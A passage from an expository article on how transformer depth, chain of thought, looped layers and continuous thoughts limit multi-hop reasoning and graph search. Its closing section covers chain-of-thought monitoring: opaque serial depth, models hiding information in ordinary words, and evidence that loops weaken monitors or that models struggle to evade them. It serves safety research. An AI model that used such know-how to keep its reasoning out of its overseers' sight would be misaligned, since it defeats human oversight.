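| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, a much older model, reached 9.7 percent on two hops and 3.9 percent on three. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini has no official way to switch off reasoning, and some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

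Filler adds positions but no layers, much like the blank tokens in the theory of padded transformers. Gemini 3 Pro therefore already had enough layers for the questions it answered only when given filler. Repeating the question helped about as much, perhaps because tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first.

Models follow chains more easily when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a complete table for each hop, so it only had to match entries. When the tables and question were repeated, it followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75 percent of the time.

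Even with the facts in the prompt, models don't learn such chains easily from general training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on birth years that could be found only through an intermediate person. When no other text surrounded the facts, all the models answered the one-hop version almost perfectly, but only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50 percent on two hops, and most models stayed near guessing.

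It is not clear whether deeper language models can handle more hops. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish the number of layers, and newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4, for example, beat its successor Opus 4.5 on the natural-fact questions. Among open models, depth usually increases together with width and training data, so a better score can't be attributed to depth alone. Yao and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, still needed far more data for each additional hop.

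## Do written reasoning steps or repeated layers remove the limit?

The limits so far apply to a single pass through the model. A language model that writes out its reasoning, called *chain of thought*, makes one pass for each token it writes, and that token becomes input for the next pass. Within a pass, information moves only from one layer to the next, so a longer prompt doesn't allow more steps in sequence, but each written token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. A 52-layer model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token answer makes 101 passes, so it can apply 5,252 layers in sequence.

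Only the token returns to the first layer. In Muse Glimmer, a token carries at most 17.6 bits, which is enough to name a vertex but not to list many of them. A chain of lookups only requires naming one vertex at a time. To follow A→B→C→D, the model can write B, look up B's successor, write C, and so on. A two-layer model can follow a long path this way, writing one token per hop.

### What a given number of steps adds

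Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, bounded what transformers of fixed depth can solve if they write $t(n)$ tokens on inputs of length $n$:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

TIME and SPACE contain the problems that a Turing machine, a theoretical computer whose heads move along tapes, can solve within the stated time or memory. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored.

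For the first inclusion, each written token records what the machine wrote, how its heads moved and its new state at one step. To read the symbol under a head, the transformer must find the last step when the head was in the same place. The head's position is the sum of its past moves, but attention can only average them, so the same position gives different averages at different times. Position 3 gives an average of 0.3 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 6. The model therefore pairs each average with one divided by the number of steps. The pairs (0.3, 1/10) and (0.5, 1/6) both point in the direction (3, 1), so they match once layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, removes their lengths.

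| Written steps | What fixed-depth transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about $\log n$ | only problems in L |
| about $n$ | everything a finite automaton can, such as parity |
| about $n^2$ | directed reachability as well |
| any polynomial | exactly P, the problems solvable in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps helps. If the vocabulary is fixed, a counting argument explains why. With two symbols and $3\log_2 n$ steps, there are only $n^3$ possible texts. A TC0 circuit can test all of them in parallel by checking whether each token is the one the transformer would write after the preceding tokens. Exactly one text passes, and its last token is the answer. So if TC0 differs from L, a transformer can't solve even undirected connectivity with this many steps.

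Longer chains of thought let transformers solve more problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable $r(n) \geq n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some problem is solvable with about $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps but not with $r(n)$. Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds, together with the classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems in more time, separate only $t$ steps from about $t^9$. Le and colleagues closed most of this gap by padding the input with blank symbols. If $n^{1.01}$ steps solved no more problems than $n$ steps, padding would extend that equality to higher and higher powers until it contradicted the separation between $t$ and $t^9$. The proof needs no conjecture, but it doesn't show that any particular graph problem needs long chains.

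### How many steps reachability needs

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies simplified transformers in which each head attends to a single position. It proves that they need a number of reasoning steps at least proportional to the input length to solve reachability, parity and multiplication. The proofs don't rely on any unproven conjecture.

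The proof fixes part of the input so that the attention heads attend to the fixed positions. Each vector then depends on only a constant number of the remaining inputs, and a chain much shorter than the input depends on only a few of them. Fixing those few determines the answer while most of the input is still free to vary. Such a chain can't compute parity, because flipping any free bit changes the answer. Ordinary transformers use softmax attention, which can average over many positions, so the bound may not hold for them. But when Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity and kept only every $k$-th step of the written solution, the models succeeded only up to about $k = 3$.

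*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) studies chain length in the BAPO model described earlier. With constant limits on the summary and the selected tokens, reachability on a graph with $m$ edges requires on the order of $m$ written tokens. Following a single chain of pointers requires only as many tokens as the chain is long, even in a much longer input. In the paper's experiments, the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used on reachability grew roughly linearly with the input, and accuracy dropped greatly when the token budget was too small. The theorem is about an abstract model, but the experiments suggest its prediction is realistic.

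### One long chain or many short ones

A model can write many short chains of reasoning steps and take a vote instead of writing one long chain. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the two methods on deciding which of two vertices is connected to a starting vertex. A model can solve this task with one chain of polynomial length, but voting over chains of constant length is subject to the TC0 limit described earlier.

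One analysis of reasoning chains of intermediate length replaces the transformer with an algorithm that can only query the neighbours of one vertex at a time. On two separate paths of $\ell$ edges each, $\ell - 1$ queries always find the answer, but with $(\ell - 2)/2$ or fewer queries the algorithm does exactly as well as a coin toss.

Their *bridge graph* makes the task hard even when the number of queries exceeds the length of the shortest path. It is a row of about $d$ intersections in which a short path of $\ell$ edges and a long path of $2\ell$ edges join each intersection to the next. The input has two copies of this graph, and the algorithm must explore outwards from the start. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, they proved that

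- some algorithm with $(1+\delta)\,2\ell d$ queries succeeds with probability at least $1 - e^{-\delta^2 d/2}$;
- no algorithm with at most $(1-\delta)\,\tfrac{3}{2}\ell d$ queries succeeds with probability above $\tfrac{1}{2} + e^{-3\delta^2 d/4}$.

When $d = 1{,}000$, $\ell = 10$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the shortest path has about 10,000 edges. A run of 24,000 queries almost never fails, while a run of 12,000 is right with probability at most $1/2 + 10^{-13}$. To be right two times out of three, a majority vote would need more than $10^{24}$ of the shorter runs. The shorter runs fail because they have to guess the short path at nearly every intersection.

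Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with three kinds of written solution. On the deepest graphs, models trained on complete depth-first searches, including the wrong turns, always produced a valid route to the right vertex. Models trained on a direct path did so 11 percent of the time, and those trained on the shortest path 0 percent. The shortest-path models behaved as if they chose at random at each intersection, which would succeed once in 768 attempts. Training a direct-path model further on its own correct solutions raised its score on easier graphs from 21 to 92 percent in four rounds, and its written solutions grew longer.

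The exponential gap holds for the query algorithm, but Mirtaheri and colleagues did not prove that transformers share that algorithm's restriction. A transformer with enough layers can examine the neighbours of more than one vertex before it writes a token.

### Depth-first search with two layers

Ma and Sojoudi studied how deep and wide a transformer must be to write a correct depth-first search of a directed graph. At each step, the search moves to a child, which is an unvisited vertex that the current vertex points to. If there is none, it returns to the parent, the vertex from which it first reached the current one.

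As shown earlier, one layer needs $Hdp$ to grow in proportion to the number of edges just to find a vertex's only child. On dense graphs with $N$ vertices, $Hdp$ must therefore be on the order of $N^2$. The hard graphs in the proof have about $(N/3)^2$ edges, or 110,889 for 1,000 vertices.

Two layers need only a constant number of heads, $O(N)$ numbers per position and $O(\log N)$ bits per number, for a product of $O(N \log N)$. This is nearly optimal, because the search must store the set of vertices it has visited. There are $2^N$ possible sets, so storing the set alone takes $N$ bits.

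As in the dictionary lookup, the first layer copies each token's predecessor, so each written vertex also carries the one before it. The second layer has two heads, which add up scores without a softmax:

- The *forward head* gives 2 points to every child of the current vertex and subtracts 2 points from a vertex for each time it appears in the written search.
- The *backtracking head* gives a vertex 1 point for each move from it to the current vertex and subtracts 1 point for each move in the other direction.

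The model sets negative totals from each head to zero, adds the two results and writes the vertex with the highest score. In the five-vertex graph with edges A→B, B→C, B→D, C→D and E→D, suppose the search starts at A, is looking for E, and has written A, B, C, D, C so far:

| Vertex | Forward head | Backtracking head | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −4 | −1 | 0 |
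| D | 2 − 2 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model goes back to B. Vertex D gets no points because the search has already visited it and returned. The same rules then lead from B back to A, where the search ends without finding E. A search of $N$ vertices takes at most $2N - 2$ moves, since it enters each vertex except the start at most once and backtracks from it at most once.

### How look-ahead saves written steps

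With $k \geq 3$ layers, the model can look $h = 1 + 2^{k-3}$ hops ahead before each move, a range Ma and Sojoudi call the *horizon*. If an unvisited child is at most $h - 1$ hops from the target, the search moves to that child. Otherwise it follows the ordinary rule.

Suppose the starting vertex has two branches. One is a dead end with 100 vertices, and the other reaches the target in 5 hops. If the ordinary search tries the dead end first, it writes 100 moves in, 100 moves back and 5 moves to the target.

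| Layers | Horizon | Written moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 205 |
| 3 | 2 | 205 |
| 4 | 3 | 205 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first vertex on the right branch is four hops from the target. A model with four layers can check only two hops beyond a child, so it saves no tokens, but adding a fifth layer saves 200. If the target were one hop farther away, a five-layer model would write 206 moves and would need a sixth layer to write fewer.

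The horizon grows exponentially with depth, but the number of saved steps need not. Ma and Sojoudi calculated the worst-case efficiency, the shortest distance divided by the number of moves, for a stronger policy that always picks the child closest to the target:

$$\frac{h+1}{2n - h - 3}$$

where $n \geq h + 2$ is the number of reachable vertices. For 1,000 vertices, efficiency is 0.3 percent with five layers and 0.5 percent with six. Only a horizon close to the size of the graph guarantees a direct route, and for 1,000 vertices that takes 13 layers. Their transformer doesn't implement this stronger policy. It checks only whether a child is close enough, so it may take a two-hop route when the target is one hop away.

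The construction also needs much more numerical precision as the horizon grows, because it stores counts of walks. These counts can become so large that the proof uses on the order of $2^{k-3}\log N$ bits per number, or about 10,000 bits for 13 layers and 1,000 vertices. The log-depth reachability construction avoids such large numbers by storing only yes-or-no values. Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead model also has no causal mask, so an ordinary language model couldn't run the construction unchanged.

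### Learning the search

Ma and Sojoudi proved that training finds the two-layer solution under favourable conditions. They fixed the first layer and most of the second, and trained only the matrices that produce the second layer's attention scores. The training examples all came from one small graph, a hub with several children and a short path leading to it, with the vertices renamed in every possible way. Because the names are interchangeable, each matrix keeps one value on its diagonal and one value everywhere else, so training changes only eight numbers.

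As the training time $t$ increases, the forward scores grow like $2\log t$ and the backtracking scores like $\log t$. The model therefore learns to prefer an unvisited child and to backtrack only when there is none. The theorem covers every directed graph with $N$ vertices, not only the training graph. If training starts from suitable small weights, the worst-case loss is at most a constant times $t^{-(N-1)/N}$.

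In an experiment with 16 vertices, Ma and Sojoudi tested 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The model was correct on most of them from about $t = 40$ and on all of them from about $t = 20{,}000$, and the scores grew at nearly the predicted rates. This shows that the solution generalizes once the rest of the model is in place, but not that a whole transformer would find it or that training would discover the look-ahead layers.

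### Looped transformers

A *looped transformer* sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. Four layers applied ten times have the depth of a 40-layer model but the parameters of only four layers, and the number of passes can increase with the size of the input. The log-depth reachability construction can run as a looped transformer because every round of squaring uses the same two layers.

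Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that, with polynomially many padding tokens, transformers that loop on the order of $(\log n)^d$ times can solve exactly the problems in TC$^d$, which is defined like TC0 but with circuits of depth on the order of $(\log n)^d$. Looping on the order of $\log n$ times is enough to solve every problem in NL, including directed reachability. By contrast, writing only logarithmically many tokens from a fixed vocabulary doesn't take a transformer beyond TC0. Each loop updates the vectors at all positions, while a written step adds a single token.

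For a graph with 1,000 vertices, ten rounds of squaring replace a written search of up to 1,998 moves, but the squaring construction also needs a billion padding tokens. Repeated layers probably can't replace every long chain of written steps, because some problems in P, such as evaluating circuits, are thought to need more depth than any fixed power of $\log n$.

Trained looped models have so far used their depth less efficiently. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) trained one on reachability questions with one to five hops. The model needed at least as many passes as hops, and with one pass fewer its accuracy dropped to chance. Given enough passes, it also solved eight-hop questions perfectly, but it failed at ten. The model apparently learned to advance one hop per pass instead of using repeated squaring, which covers eight hops in three rounds.

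### Continuous thoughts

A model can also feed its last vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced this method, COCONUT, in 2024 and called the returned vectors *continuous thoughts*. In Muse Glimmer, such a vector would hold 106,496 bits, compared with 17.6 for a token.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows how this extra capacity helps with directed reachability. The model receives a list of edges, a starting vertex and two candidates, and has to decide which candidate the start can reach. A continuous thought can hold the sum of the codes of many vertices at once. In the five-vertex graph, the search from A proceeds as follows:

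| Continuous thoughts | Vertices in the sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | A, B |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |

In each step, attention finds all edges that leave the current set of nodes and adds their endpoints to the set. If the candidates are D and E, the model can choose D after two steps. A written search has to commit to one branch and may need to backtrack.

A two-layer transformer can solve reachability in this way with as many continuous thoughts as the graph's diameter. The set grows by only one hop per step, because the causal mask prevents edge tokens from using later thoughts to extend their own sets. A thousand-hop path therefore takes a thousand thoughts, while a looped model that doubles its range each round takes about ten rounds. The vectors must also be large enough to hold the codes of all the vertices.

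### What a model can work out without writing

If long serial reasoning has to pass through written text, people or other AI systems can check that text for signs of bad intentions. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat the whole answering process as one circuit and mark the nodes that people can interpret, such as written tokens. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path between such nodes, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing.

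Finding the shallowest circuit for a computation is usually infeasible, but any circuit that performs it gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Adding $n$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, so a single layer adds many steps to the depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a stricter rule for which outputs count as interpretable. The model must have learned to produce them from human-readable data, and developers must not add new kinds of output or turn the tokens into a code for something else. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate the depth as

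$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

For Muse Glimmer with a 128,000-token prompt, this gives 4,472 steps if we treat all its layers as full attention. Three passes through all the layers would triple that figure, and a thousand continuous thoughts would multiply it by about a thousand. Ordinary written reasoning doesn't change the figure, however long the reasoning is. Among open-weight models with written reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000 steps, and the numbers have grown slowly in recent years.

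Some looped designs weaken the argument further by sharing one store of keys and values across all passes. A later token's early layers can then read the results of an earlier token's late layers, which they can't do in the usual design. This lets unwritten reasoning continue from token to token, so the opaque depth grows with the length of the text.

A low number doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is informative, because training can garble it and a model might hide information in ordinary words. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave these possibilities out of the measure so that developers can calculate it before training. They recommend using it alongside direct tests of whether monitors can understand the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite some evidence that monitoring works better when a model needs written reasoning. In experiments, models that needed it for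 a task struggled to evade a monitor while still solving the task.

Depth is also an imprecise measure of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Without written steps, language models follow far fewer hops than their depth allows, and filler tokens can raise their accuracy without adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues also consider DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long sequences of very small calculations.

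OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to apply the measure from outside the company. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than earlier OpenAI models' reasoning, and some reports suggest that it uses loops. OpenAI's chief scientist has said its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of the models just before Astra, but it is unclear what made the reasoning harder to monitor.

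*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of loops more directly, using two Ouro models with four, six and eight passes. When a monitor read only the written reasoning, its success fell with more passes on one group of tasks under stress tests and stayed fairly stable on the other five. The largest drops came when the monitor saw only the model's actions. On a legal judgment task, the score for the smaller model fell from 93 to 32 percent between four and eight passes, while that for the larger model rose from 96 to 99 percent.
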